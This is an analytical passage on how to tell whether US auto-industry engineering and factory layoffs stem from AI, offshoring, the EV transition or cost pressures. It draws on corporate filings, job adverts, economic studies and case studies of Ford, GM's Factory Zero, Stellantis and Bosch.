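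The New York Fed's survey gives her argument some support. Among service firms that use AI, 15% said they had hired fewer workers than they would have without it, nearly four times the share that had laid anyone off. But 13% said they had hired more workers because of AI, and the survey doesn't record how many jobs were involved in either case. The Fed did ask managers what they would have done without AI, which announcements leave out, but the answers are still the employers' own.

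## Offshoring: checking whether the work moved abroad

US employers almost never give relocation abroad as the reason for job cuts, so testing for offshoring requires looking for the work abroad. If a company moved engineering work overseas, engineers doing the same kind of work should appear at one of its foreign sites, or at a supplier's, at about the time the domestic jobs disappeared.

If the work moved abroad, the jobs added there should match the jobs cut at home in kind as well as number. A carmaker that dismisses 300 brake engineers in Michigan and hires 300 accountants in India has not offshored its brake engineering. Growth abroad is weak evidence by itself, because a foreign office can take on new projects while the home office shrinks for another reason. Checking for offshoring takes several sources, since each records only part of the move.

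### Filings, job adverts and government records

Some companies break down their staff by country in their annual reports. General Motors' *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists about 68,000 salaried employees worldwide, 47,000 of them in the United States. An analyst can check whether the US share, about 69%, has fallen from earlier years. But salaried staff include lawyers and accountants as well as engineers, and GM gives no separate figure for engineers or for India. GM's spending on research and development fell from $9.9 billion in 2023 to $8.5 billion in 2025. Cheaper engineers abroad could explain some of that fall, but so could GM's decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

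Ford reports its headcount only for the United States and the rest of the world. Excluding its lending arm, it employed about 87,000 people in the United States at the end of both 2024 and 2025, while the number elsewhere fell from 78,000 to 76,000. Those totals include factory workers, so a plant closure abroad can hide growth at an engineering office, even in the same city. Ford closed its car plant in Chennai, India, in 2022 but kept its engineering and business centre there.

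Job adverts are more specific, because each one gives a place and a list of tasks. In 2026 General Motors advertised in Bengaluru for an engineer to make sure crankshafts from outside suppliers met quality and timing targets. Another GM advert there was for a manager to recruit and train engineers who run ergonomic simulations for new vehicle programmes. GM no longer sells cars in India, so most of this work must serve other markets. The adverts don't show whether anyone in Michigan used to do it, or whether the new recruits will replace people who left the Bengaluru office. To show that the work moved, an analyst would need adverts from both places over a long period, with the same job title becoming rarer in Michigan and more common in Bengaluru.

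Visa filings cover people who come to the United States, so they are only indirect evidence of offshoring. Before hiring someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, an employer must file an application that gives the job title, wage and place of work. The Department of Labor publishes these applications. A contractor that plans to place the worker with a client must name the client, so the data can show that an Indian engineering firm has staff at a US carmaker. Some of those workers learn the work so they can pass it to colleagues abroad, while others do it on site. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. A fall in filings after that date could mean that contractors are doing more of the work in India.

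Supplier contracts would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish them, and engineering contractors often announce deals without naming the client. Some details emerge when a project goes wrong. Bloomberg's *Stellantis Hires €50,000 Engineers in Brazil, India to Save* reports that the Indian contractor Tata Consultancy Services originally developed Stellantis's "Smart Car" platform. People familiar with the project said dozens of French and Italian engineers later had to fly in to fix its steering system.

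For decades, Trade Adjustment Assistance provided the closest thing to an official ruling on whether jobs had moved abroad. This federal programme offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports or offshoring. A group of three workers, a union or the employer could file a petition, and the Department of Labor investigated the firm and published its decision. The decisions covered only workers for whom someone had petitioned, and a certification did not mean that trade was the only cause. The department's authority to certify new groups lapsed on July 1, 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, so engineers laid off during the AI boom have not been able to get such an investigation.

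The widest official count of US multinationals' staff at home and abroad comes from surveys by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal statistical agency. Harrison and McMillan (2006) report in *Outsourcing Jobs?* that in 1999 a company had to include any foreign affiliate whose sales, assets or net income exceeded $7 million. They compared the survey results for Germany and Sweden with those countries' own statistics and found them close. The firms surveyed also carried out more than 80% of private US research and development, so the surveys reach most large employers of engineers. The surveys leave out work sent to independent contractors, which are not affiliates. The bureau also keeps individual companies' answers confidential, so the public can see totals for an industry but not for a single company such as Ford.

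### The carmakers' foreign engineering centres

Ford's main centre in India is in Chennai. In November 2016, Ford (2016) announced a campus there, due to be finished by early 2019, that would bring together 9,000 employees from six sites. With 12,000 people, it would be the company's second-largest workplace after Dearborn, Michigan. *Ford to build more EV software capability at Chennai tech hub* (Dalvi, 2024) still puts the workforce at 12,000 and reports plans for another 3,000. About a year later, Automobil India's *AI is driving a total overhaul at this American automotive giant* gave a figure of more than 12,000 for all of India and reported a new Bengaluru office for 350 specialists. Ford's Indian website gives "over 11,000".

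Ford planned this expansion six years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't have prompted it. The round numbers also suggest that the Indian workforce stopped growing much once it reached the planned size. If Ford filled the campus on schedule, its Indian headcount barely changed in the years when it was cutting staff in Michigan. Recruitment doesn't point to rapid growth either. Elets News Network's *Ford Business Solutions expands in India with new Bengaluru office* (2025) reports that about 1,050 people joined in Chennai in 2024, roughly 9% of the workforce. If a tenth of the staff left that year, the new hires would not have replaced them all.

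Ford's staff in Chennai do some of the same kinds of work as its engineers in Dearborn. According to Elets News Network, about 30% of Ford's Indian staff work in product development and engineering, and 40% in technology roles. With a workforce of 12,000, that would be about 3,600 and 4,800 people. Half of Ford's global enterprise technology team is in Chennai. Rediff (2024) reports that the Chennai staff help with computer-aided design, engineering simulation and software for the F-Series, Explorer, Transit and Ranger. Ford could have moved particular tasks to them without enlarging the team, by dropping some of the team's older work, so headcounts alone can't show whether it did.

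GM has had an engineering centre in Bengaluru for many years. Autocar Professional's *Where GM gets its tech prowess*, written while GM still sold cars in India, reported that the centre had 2,000 engineers. Some of them were adapting Chinese models for Indian buyers, which is local work, not offshoring. GM kept the centre after it left the Indian market. By 2018, according to Autocar Professional's *GM’s tech centre in Bangalore churns out new vehicle technologies*, the engineers there were working on infotainment systems, vehicle electrification and autonomous driving. The 2026 adverts show that the centre is still hiring, but without a dated headcount we can't tell whether it grew while GM was cutting salaried staff in the United States.

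The best-documented case of offshoring is at Stellantis. In March 2024 the company laid off about 400 salaried staff, mainly in engineering, technology and software at its site in Auburn Hills, Michigan. KEYT's *Stellantis lays off about 400 salaried workers* links the cuts to the transition to electric vehicles and puts them at about 2% of the workforce in those fields. That percentage implies a workforce of 20,000, probably the worldwide total, so the share lost in Michigan would have been larger. In Fortune (2024) the company attributed the layoffs to efficiency and costs. A mechanical engineer who had just lost his job suspected that the company was trying to move work to "low-cost countries" and said it was sending many jobs to India, Mexico and Brazil.

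Bloomberg's reporting a few weeks later supports the engineer. People familiar with the plans said Stellantis wanted about two-thirds of its engineers in lower-cost countries in the longer term. It already had almost 4,000 in Brazil, many of them working on global projects, and planned to hire about 500 more. The 400 people it laid off in Auburn Hills included specialists in electronics and controls, while the company was recruiting electronics engineers in Mexico. This is close to the match the test requires, although Bloomberg did not report the number of jobs in Mexico.

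The savings were large enough to explain the policy without AI. An engineer in the United States or France cost $150,000 to $200,000 a year including benefits, and one in Mexico, Brazil or India as little as 20% or 30% of that. Moving 400 jobs that cost $175,000 each to countries where they cost a quarter as much would save about $52 million a year. Repairs like those to the Smart Car's steering would reduce the saving. The president of a United Auto Workers local also blamed a shortage of engineers for launch problems at the company's truck plant in Sterling Heights, Michigan.

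Some foreign centres have shrunk as well. Opel, the German carmaker now part of Stellantis, had 7,700 engineering staff in Rüsselsheim when its previous French owner bought it in 2017. ClubAlfa's *Rüsselsheim’s disappearing act* puts the number at 1,650, soon to fall to just over 1,000. In February 2023 Ford said it would cut 2,800 engineering jobs in Europe by 2025, leaving about 3,400. Renault cut about 1,500 engineering jobs in France while building up centres in Romania, Brazil and South Korea, according to Bloomberg.

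Cuts at a foreign centre don't rule out offshoring, because the work may have moved from an expensive country to a cheaper one. A company may cut jobs in both Germany and Michigan because it is moving the work to Brazil or because it is developing fewer models. Only in the first case would the cheaper sites grow in the specialities that were cut.

Carmakers also hire engineers in high-cost countries. Stellantis is hiring 1,400 people in Sochaux, France, 700 of them engineers, according to ClubAlfa. In 2025 David Zatz, who writes for Chrysler enthusiasts, pointed out adverts for Stellantis powertrain engineers, including one for a job in Auburn Hills, Michigan. The listings covered petrol, hybrid and battery-electric vehicles. Carlos Tavares, the chief executive who had pushed the cost cuts, had left in December 2024.

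### Separating trade from technology

Economists faced a similar problem when American factories lost jobs to both Chinese imports and computers. *Untangling Trade and Technology* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2015) compared 722 "commuting zones", groups of counties within which most people live and work. It measured a zone's exposure to trade by the growth in Chinese imports per worker in the industries the zone specialised in. It measured exposure to technology by the share of workers in routine occupations, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, which computers could most easily take over.

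Strong American demand raises both imports and employment, which hides some of the damage imports do in a simple comparison, so the economists isolated the growth in Chinese imports that also occurred in eight other rich countries. That growth was more likely to come from China's growing competitiveness. They predicted each zone's share of routine jobs from the industries it had in 1950, long before computers became cheap.

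Across the country, exposure to Chinese imports was almost unrelated to the share of routine jobs, with a correlation of −0.02 in the 1990s and 0.01 from 2000 to 2007. The places that lost furniture and toy factories to China were mostly not the places with the most routine jobs, which made it possible to separate the two effects. From 1990 to 2007, an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker reduced the share of working-age people with jobs by 0.83 percentage points over a decade. The effect of a larger share of routine jobs on total employment was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

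The table gives the results within manufacturing. Each figure is the difference between a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th, in percentage points of the working-age population per decade.

| Manufacturing jobs | Higher exposure to imports | Higher exposure to computers |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial, professional and technical | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Clerical and sales | −0.05 | 0.00 |
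| Production | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| All other | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| Total | −0.56 | +0.08 |

None of the estimated effects of computers on manufacturing employment is statistically distinguishable from zero. But managerial, professional and technical workers, a group that includes engineers, account for nearly 40% of the manufacturing jobs lost to imports. Import competition cut jobs across whole industries, from the assembly line to the design office, while computers mainly changed which occupations people worked in. This suggests that if AI is replacing carmakers' engineers at a particular task, employers in other industries should also be cutting people who do that task, whereas losses caused by foreign competition or offshoring should be concentrated in the car industry.

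The effect sizes don't carry over to today's engineering layoffs. Autor and colleagues measured imports of goods, so an engineer in their data could lose her job because her factory closed, without anyone abroad taking over her work. Computers of that period also could not do much engineering. Their method relied on there being little overlap between exposure to trade and exposure to automation, which may no longer be true. They note that many routine tasks suit both automation and offshoring. Much engineering work now does too, because people anywhere can do it on a computer and AI systems can do parts of it. This overlap is a serious confounder in statistical studies of AI.

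Harrison and McMillan studied multinational companies using confidential data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Between 1982 and 1999, US manufacturing multinationals cut their American workforce from nearly 12 million to just under 8 million, while their foreign affiliates added a little over 1 million jobs. Even if each new foreign job had replaced one American job, most of the losses would need another explanation.

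To estimate how much offshoring had contributed, the two economists tested how American employment at these firms responded to wages in the countries where they had affiliates. They allowed for changes in demand, technology and the price of equipment. Harrison and McMillan (2011), in *Offshoring, International Trade, and American Workers*, report that a 10-percentage-point fall in wages in low-income countries went with a 1% fall in the parent firms' US employment. They then divided up a 17-point decline in US manufacturing employment:

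| Cause | Percentage points of the decline |
|---|---|
| Cheaper equipment, which replaced workers | 12 |
| Lower wages in low-income countries where the firms had expanded | 2.4 |
| Competition from imports | 2 |

By this estimate, machines reduced employment five times as much as offshoring did. *Multinationals, Offshoring and the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing*, a later study covering 1993 to 2011, found that plants owned by multinationals accounted for 41% of the fall in manufacturing employment. American plants that had recently become part of a multinational lost jobs while their parent firms imported more components. The 41% includes jobs lost at multinational-owned plants for any reason, so it doesn't contradict the smaller estimate for offshoring. But the later period includes China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and offshoring may well have been eliminating more jobs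 by then.

The most useful finding for engineers is that lower wages abroad reduced American employment when the two workforces did similar jobs, but were associated with more American jobs when a company split its production into stages and sent parts abroad for further processing. In Ford's case, much depends on whether staff in Chennai run simulations at the request of an engineer in Dearborn or take responsibility for a component that Dearborn used to design. More simulation in Chennai could make the Dearborn engineer more productive and worth keeping, while handing over the component would make her redundant.

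Harrison and McMillan also found that US employment and employment at affiliates in other rich countries tended to move together, but mainly because both were falling. The shrinking offices in Rüsselsheim and Auburn Hills fit that pattern. They could not tell how many American jobs would have survived if the firms had not moved work abroad, since some of those firms might have gone out of business. Their data also mostly cover factory workers, from a period when sending a design file to India was much harder than it is now.

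### When AI and offshoring act together

AI can encourage or discourage offshoring, depending on whether it reduces the cost of managing work abroad by more than it reduces the savings on wages. Suppose a piece of work takes an engineer one year and costs $175,000 in Michigan or $43,750 in India, a difference of $131,250. Coordinating the work across time zones and correcting mistakes costs $100,000, so moving it saves $31,250. If AI halves the labour needed in both places, the difference in wages falls to $65,625. Moving the work then no longer saves money unless AI also cuts the cost of coordination and corrections by more than a third.

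AI may well cut that cost by translating, documenting old designs or checking files before a colleague sees them. Ford's experience in India offers some hints. Mike Amend, its chief enterprise technology officer, told Automobil India that Ford's AI learns from successful repairs and recommends the same fix to technicians elsewhere. Such know-how used to stay with the people who had done the repair, and it is easier to share once a system has recorded it. Amend attributed the Bengaluru office to a shortage of AI specialists, not to wages.

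Headcounts can mislead when AI and offshoring combine. Suppose a firm has 800 engineers in the United States and 200 in India, all equally productive. An AI tool lets the Indian team do the work of 300 people, so the firm transfers 100 engineers' worth of work from the United States and lays off 100 Americans. The Indian headcount hasn't changed, so a search for new jobs abroad finds nothing. The headcount decomposition attributes about 79% of the American loss to a fall in labour per unit of work and only 21% to a fall in the home share, even though all 100 jobs were lost because the work moved.

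Whether AI caused those layoffs depends on what the firm would have done without AI. If the firm could easily have hired another 100 engineers in India at a quarter of the cost, the American jobs would have gone anyway. If it couldn't have found them, as Amend's remark about scarce talent suggests may happen in some fields, AI made the move possible, and both AI and offshoring caused the layoffs. Ford's flat headcount in India is consistent with AI-enabled offshoring, but also with no work having moved. Records of which office signs off each component would show whether it had.

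According to Amend, the group that builds Ford's automation technology is also in India, and Indian engineers did much of the work on the company's own language models. If one of these tools takes over a task in Dearborn and a job is lost there as a result, AI has replaced that job, even though Ford has hired software developers in Chennai. This doesn't count as offshoring, because the developers in Chennai do a different kind of work from the job that was lost.

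AI could also replace offshore staff before it replaces anyone at home, because companies often send abroad the work that is easiest to specify. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services said it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI productivity gains were the reason. A cut like this would not show up in an American carmaker's payroll, even if AI had taken over work the contractor did for the carmaker. If a carmaker with 640 engineers at home and 360 abroad used AI to eliminate 180 of the foreign jobs, its home share would rise from 64% to 78% and its American headcount would stay the same. Counting only American jobs would therefore understate how many jobs AI can replace.

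So far, AI has not stopped large companies from building engineering offices in India. In March, Airbus opened a 5,000-seat technology centre in Bengaluru for engineering, digital work, customer services and procurement (Airbus, 2026). The seat count measures capacity, not jobs, and Airbus presents the centre as part of its commitment to Indian industry. Still, a company that expected AI to do most of this work within a few years would have little reason to build space for so many people.

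## The EV transition: checking whether the work disappeared

When a carmaker stops developing engines or drops an electric truck, that work ends rather than moving to India or to a new AI tool. In the headcount decomposition, this is a fall in the amount of work. To check for it, an analyst has to find out which products the company gave up, when, and whether the people who left were working on them.

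### Why electric cars need fewer and different engineers

A combustion engine burns fuel thousands of times a minute, and engineers must manage the resulting heat, vibration and exhaust gases. Different specialists design the pistons, the valves, the fuel injection and the exhaust treatment. Others design the gearbox, which often has eight or ten gears because an engine runs well only within a limited range of speeds. Calibration engineers then adjust the control software for each combination of car, gearbox and national emissions rules.

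An electric car usually needs a battery, a motor, one fixed gear and the electronics that feed current to the motor. It has no exhaust, so the work of meeting exhaust limits disappears. A company can also put the same motor in many models. The engineers who remain need to know electrochemistry, power electronics and software. Michigan Public (2022), reporting on Ford's electric vehicle centre in Dearborn, summed up the change as fewer parts, more automation and "different types of engineers".

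Executives at Bosch, the German car-parts maker, have long used a rule of thumb for factory staff: a diesel system takes ten workers to make, a petrol system three and an electric motor one. An analyst who measured output in cars when decomposing headcount would see labour per car fall sharply as a company switched from diesel to electric, and might credit AI with the saving. Measuring output in tasks avoids this mistake because it shows that the company has fewer tasks to do.

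New engine work fell long before today's AI tools existed. S&P Global Mobility, a data firm, counted almost 70 new engine families (groups of engines that share a basic design) worldwide in 2011, 20 in 2018 and five in 2021, a fall of more than 90% before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Robinet (2019), in the industry column *SUPPLIER EYE*, predicted that launches would drop steeply after 2021.

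Electric cars can't explain the whole fall, because most of it had happened by 2018, when they were still only a few per cent of global sales. Carmakers were also consolidating their engines so that one family could serve more models. The count leaves out work on existing engines, which still need updating to meet new rules, so engine engineers' work fell less than the count did.

Mike Colias, a Reuters journalist who wrote *Inevitable*, a book on the transition, describes Lem Yeung, an engine engineer at Ford. In 2021, Ford offered him a buyout. Layoff counts largely miss people who leave through buyouts.

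A carmaker could in principle retrain its engine specialists, but some of them didn't want to switch. In *EVs accelerate the great automotive rewiring* (Greeven and Colias, 2025), Colias recalls engineers who accepted that electric cars were great technology but found them "boring". Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has described stronger resistance. According to the car writer Noah Washington, Farley said in March 2026 that Ford's combustion team was too prejudiced against the company's electric division to support it with a competitive design. Farley was explaining an expensive failure at his own company, so his account needs some caution.

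### Two waves of cuts

In the first wave, carmakers cut combustion specialists while their electric budgets grew. Ford set up its electric division, Model e, in March 2022, and Farley wanted it to have the world's best software and electrical talent. Many of the recruits were young engineers from technology firms and electric-vehicle start-ups, according to SAE Media's *Spelling Ford with an 'E'*. Ford cut 3,000 white-collar jobs that August. Ford's total headcount would show only the difference between the cuts and the hiring, not how far the mix of skills had changed.

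The second wave went the other way. Ford's Model e lost more than $5 billion in 2024, Fortune (2025) reported. Ford delayed a three-row electric SUV by two years that April, then cancelled it in August. The $7,500 US federal tax credit for electric car buyers expired at the end of September 2025, and carmakers expected the government to stop fining them over greenhouse gas emissions. Those fines had pushed them to build more electric cars than customers wanted, according to ArcaMax.

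The carmakers then wrote down much of what they had spent, recording accounting losses on factories, tools and contracts they no longer expected to pay for themselves.

| Company | Charges | A cancelled electric product |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $19.5 billion, announced in December 2025 | F-150 Lightning pickup |
| General Motors | $1.6 billion in October 2025 and $6 billion in January 2026 | BrightDrop delivery vans |
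| Stellantis | About €22 billion in February 2026, most of it related to electric vehicles | Ram 1500 electric pickup |

An analyst can use these charges to date each retreat, and often to identify the products involved, then compare those dates with the dates of layoffs. The charges don't show how many engineers lost their jobs, since most of the money had gone on physical assets and supply contracts.

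The second wave has also revived demand for some of the skills that companies cut in the first. Ford has turned to hybrids and extended-range electric vehicles, according to *Ford is fighting against physics to build affordable EVs*. An extended-range vehicle carries a small engine that recharges the battery, so engineers have to work on both the engine and the battery. Ford has since rehired some of its veteran engineers, which suggests that it has not permanently finished with combustion work.

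The retreat from EVs is mainly American. EVs made up a record 26.1% of global car sales in May 2026, according to ASCE's *Inevitable makes compelling case that EVs will dominate global auto market* (2026), partly because the war in Iran had raised fuel prices. If falling US demand caused the layoffs, battery engineers working on cars for other markets should be safer than those working on American trucks. AI that could do a battery engineer's work would threaten both groups.

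### The programme-and-skill test

If a sector shift caused a round of layoffs, the people who left should have worked on the cancelled products or had skills that only those products needed. The cuts should begin around the time the company cancelled those products. People working on other products should keep their jobs, and their groups may even grow.

If AI had replaced the engineers, the layoffs would have occurred across products. A tool that writes test software can write it for both petrol and electric cars, so testers on both would have lost their jobs. The cuts would have begun once the tool worked, regardless of sales, and the company would still be getting the tests done.

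Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 engineers on electric cars and 1,000 on petrol cars, and nobody can move between the two. Each group has 800 drivetrain engineers and 200 software testers. The company might halve its electric work, buy an AI tool that does half of all testing, or do both.

| Group | Starting number | Electric work halved | AI does half of testing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric drivetrain engineers | 800 | −400 | 0 | −400 |
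| Electric software testers | 200 | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Petrol drivetrain engineers | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Petrol software testers | 200 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Total | 2,000 | −500 | −200 | −650 |

An outsider who knows only that 650 jobs were lost can't tell why. Broken down by group, the losses among petrol testers show the effect of AI alone, and those among electric drivetrain engineers show the effect of the cancellations alone. Electric testers were affected by both. Fifty of them would have lost their jobs from either cause alone, so the combined loss is 650 instead of 700.

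Real companies transfer some people from cancelled programmes to other products, which can push out somebody who never worked on an electric car. Purchasing and personnel staff serve every product, so some of them lose their jobs after a big cancellation too. When a company cuts staff through buyouts, the people who leave are those who like the terms, often because they are close to retirement. Managers can also use a cancellation as an occasion to bring in AI, and the dates of the layoffs will then match a sector shift even though AI also contributed.

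The test also requires knowing which engineers worked on which vehicle, and carmakers rarely publish that. The clearest public evidence therefore comes from factories, where WARN notices and local newspapers record the site, the number of workers and often the product.

GM's factory layoffs have closely followed changes in what it builds. In November 2026 it temporarily laid off 506 workers in Kansas City, Kansas, as production of the Chevrolet Bolt ended and the plant prepared to build the Equinox from mid-2027, according to *GM Announces More Than 500 Temp Layoffs In The Dote* (2026) on Tony's Kansas City, a blog quoting the local business press. GM is also closing its Brownstown plant near Detroit, which made batteries for the Cadillac Celestiq and batteries and drive units for the hybrid Corvette E-Ray. Dnistran links the closure to GM's decision to prioritise petrol vehicles (*GM Is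 Closing Its Detroit EV Battery Plant*).

Companies can also reverse layoffs of this kind. Ultium Cells, a battery company that GM owns with South Korea's LG Energy Solution, sent workers home from its Ohio plant in January 2026. In July it announced a phased return for about 850 of them, according to The Vindicator's *Ultium recharges Lordstown workforce* (2026). A company would have little reason to recall workers if machines had since taken over their work.

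### Factory Zero

GM's Factory Zero in Detroit, which builds large electric vehicles, is a harder case because GM laid people off there and installed robots within a few months. In June 2026 reporters learned that GM had added about 50 collaborative robots, or cobots, which work next to people instead of behind a barrier. Audacy, a radio company, reported that GM had replaced over 1,000 jobs with 50 robots "due to reduced demand for EV models", which attributes the same layoffs to both automation and weak demand.

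The layoffs began about a year before those reports. GM furloughed 3,400 Factory Zero workers over the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure* (2025). In late October, a month after the tax credit expired, GM said it would bring back about 2,200 of them in January to run a single shift, which left about 1,200 without work. GM blamed "slower near-term EV adoption and an evolving regulatory environment" (Michigan Public, 2025).

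GM officials at first called these layoffs temporary, but the WARN notice GM filed on November 20 listed 1,140 of them as permanent from January 5, 2026, according to CBS News' *General Motors invoking 1,140 layoffs at Detroit's Factory Zero*. Most of the workers were assembly operators. GM again cited slower adoption of electric vehicles.

In late March, GM temporarily laid off another 1,300 workers at the plant amid slow sales, according to the Miami Herald's *Automakers and workers face existential fight over robots, future*. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) reports that GM had recalled none of them when the cobots became news in June. News stories that refer to "more than 1,000" layoffs can mean either group.

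US sales of electric vehicles hit a record in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers hurried to use the tax credit, yet GM was idling Factory Zero workers for part of that quarter. This complicates GM's account, because weak demand for electric cars in general can't explain the first furloughs. Weak demand for this plant's large, expensive models is the more likely cause. Andrew Bergman, a laid-off worker and union organiser, blamed GM for choosing "to build extravagant luxury EVs". Analysts therefore need sales figures for the vehicles a plant makes, because figures for the whole market can mislead.

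The size of the cuts is also better explained by lost production than by robots. To replace the 1,300 workers laid off in March, each of the 50 cobots would have had to do the work of 26 people. If each did one person's job on each of two shifts, they would replace 100. If the plant had run two equal shifts before moving to one, output would have halved, while the number of workers GM planned to use fell by only about a third, from 3,400 to 2,200. GM would then have been using more labour per vehicle, whereas replacing people with machines should reduce it.

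Three car-parts suppliers in the Detroit area also filed notices for a total of 468 permanent layoffs, effective in December 2025 and early January 2026. CBS News doesn't connect these layoffs with Factory Zero, but the timing suggests they may be related. If GM had replaced its own workers with robots and kept production up, it would have needed as many parts as before.

The cobots do perform tasks that people used to do. Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant Where It Just Laid Off* reports that they attach body panels and other components and are made by the Japanese company Fanuc. GM spokesman Kevin Kelly said the company was installing them "alongside our team" to improve safety and ergonomics and keep the plant competitive. Cars 108's *GM Adds Robots to Michigan Plant After 1,000+ Layoffs* (2026), an article on a radio station's website, paraphrases GM as denying that it brought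 the robots in to replace workers. Kelly's quoted words are more careful and include no promise about future jobs.

James Cotton, president of United Auto Workers Local 22, which represents the plant's workers, said more than 1,000 members were laid off indefinitely and that GM should have brought some of them back instead of buying cobots. His union has filed grievances. People Matters, a personnel trade publication, reported that he also told Crain's Detroit Business that staffing was falling as the cobots took over more production work. Bergman complained that GM was using the layoffs to install machines "that can take away future work".

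Bergman's version is the strongest, because it doesn't require the robots to have caused the layoffs. GM could send people home because sales fell, automate part of the line while it was quiet, and recall fewer workers when sales recovered. The robots would then be the reason some of the layoffs became permanent. Nobody could test this in June, while the workers were still at home. The test is whether the plant needs fewer workers per vehicle when it returns to its earlier output. It would also help to know when GM ordered the cobots, since an order from before the layoffs would suggest that it had planned to use fewer people anyway.

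Even if the cobots cost some workers their jobs, AI may not be responsible, because a robot arm can repeat a programmed movement without AI. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University, told Crain's that the labour needed to build a vehicle has fallen by roughly 50% to 70% since the 1980s, and most of that fall came before modern AI.

The people at Factory Zero are production workers, but the same reasoning applies to engineers, since a company needs either group only while it has work for them on a product. To establish whether machines replaced them, an analyst has to check whether the work still exists and who or what now does it. The main difference is timing. A fall in sales can send assembly workers home within weeks, whereas engineers do most of their work before a vehicle goes on sale and are more at risk when the company cancels the next model.

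Layoff notices can miss temporary cuts like those in March because federal rules treat a layoff as a loss of employment only if it lasts more than six months. Michigan employers' notices for the first quarter of 2026 covered just over 540 workers, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Michigan layoff notices show continued pressure in EV supply chain, higher education* (2026), so they can't have included GM's 1,300. The institute, which studies employment, still found that restructuring among electric-vehicle manufacturers was one of the two main sources of disruption that quarter, along with financial trouble at colleges and universities.

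### Bosch and the slow transition in Europe

European suppliers can lose combustion-engine work as EVs replace older cars, and EV work when demand grows more slowly than expected. In September 2025 Bosch announced plans to cut about 13,000 jobs by 2030, mostly in its German car-parts business. It cited weak demand, strong price competition, and slower growth than it had expected in the markets for electric vehicles and hydrogen. It also said it had to close a cost gap of €2.5 billion a year.

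The first part of that explanation describes a sector shift. Bosch's diesel business was shrinking, and the electric business meant to replace it was behind schedule. By Bosch's own ratio, it would have needed far fewer factory workers even if the transition had been on time. Under the programme-and-skill test, cuts at diesel-parts sites would count as losses from the shift, while electric-drive specialists should lose jobs only where their projects were delayed or cancelled.

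The €2.5 billion gap is a different kind of reason, because a company can close it by cutting staff anywhere, including departments that have nothing to do with engines or batteries. Bosch's total of 13,000 combines job cuts made for both reasons. Separating them would take a breakdown by product and occupation. Cuts to administrative staff who serve the whole company would be better evidence of cost-cutting than of the switch to EVs.

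## Cost-cutting: budgets, over-hiring and comparison with rival firms

A company can cut engineers because money is tighter, even if its products, sites and tools stay the same. While AI was spreading, US employers also faced tariffs, the end of a hiring boom, higher interest rates and a change in the tax treatment of research. The last three all came in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an analyst who only compares jobs before and after its release will attribute the effects of all three to AI.

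### Four pressures and their dates

Employers advertised far more jobs than usual as the economy recovered from the pandemic. An index of US job adverts from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, rose from 100 in February 2020 to a peak of roughly 160 in early 2022, then fell to 102.4 by late April 2026. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* concludes that no industry hired as frantically as software in 2022 or cut back as hard in 2024 and 2025. Banking and finance had the second-largest boom. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, told CIO Dive that overstaffing after the pandemic partly explains the weak market for technology jobs, and that AI adoption is a more recent factor.

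A firm that over-hired can cut staff and still have all the capacity it had in 2019. Its cuts should fall mainly on the departments that grew fastest, and headcount should settle near its old trend. Recent recruits are the most likely to be laid off.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022 and took them above 5% in 2023. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce the present value of projects that pay off late. A robotaxi service expected to earn $100 million in ten years is worth about $91 million today at 1% interest and $61 million at 5%. Higher rates therefore threaten the jobs of people doing long-range research, or working at young firms funded by investors, more than those of engineers updating next year's truck.

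The tax change concerns Section 174 of the US tax code, which covers research costs, including the wages of engineers and software developers. Until the end of 2021, a firm could deduct these costs in full in the year it paid them. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years for research in the United States and fifteen for research abroad, starting halfway through the first year.

Suppose a software firm takes in $10 million a year and spends all of it on American developers. It had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it could deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it owed 21% tax on the other $9 million, or $1.89 million. If its revenue and spending stayed the same, the tax bill would fall each year as deductions for earlier years' spending built up, reaching zero in the sixth year.

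The Section 174 rule was hardest on growing firms with thin profits, and it made research staff more expensive whether or not AI could do their work. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with that tax year, and kept the fifteen-year rule for research abroad. Section 174 is therefore a poor explanation for cuts to American engineers since mid-2025. It doesn't fit GM's earlier history well either, because the company's research spending rose from $7.9 billion in 2021 to $9.8 billion in 2022, the year the rule took effect, according to its 2022 annual report.

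Tariffs came last, in 2025. Prusa (2026) points out in *The Impact of Japanese-brand Automakers on U.S. Employment* that they raise costs for every carmaker in the country, because they apply to parts, steel and aluminium as well as finished cars. Constant changes to the tariffs also disrupt carmakers' three- or four-year vehicle development plans. Tariffs cost Ford $2 billion in 2025, and the company expected a similar cost in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Ford Sees Profit Rebound After $900 Million Tariff Surprise* (2026). At $175,000 each, $2 billion would pay for more than 11,000 engineers, equivalent to over a third of Ford's US salaried staff.

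Ford nevertheless had about as many US employees at the end of 2025 as a year earlier. The clearest losses since the tariffs have been in factories. *Trump hails 'booming investment' in Detroit while auto manufacturing jobs have fallen* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that car manufacturing employment had dropped every month since April 2025. Engineers would feel the effect later, if a company postponed a model to save money. Some engineers could benefit, since a firm that brings production back to the United States needs people to set up the lines. GM plans to spend about $4 billion to do this in Tennessee, Kansas and Michigan.

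### Did the decline start before usable tools existed?

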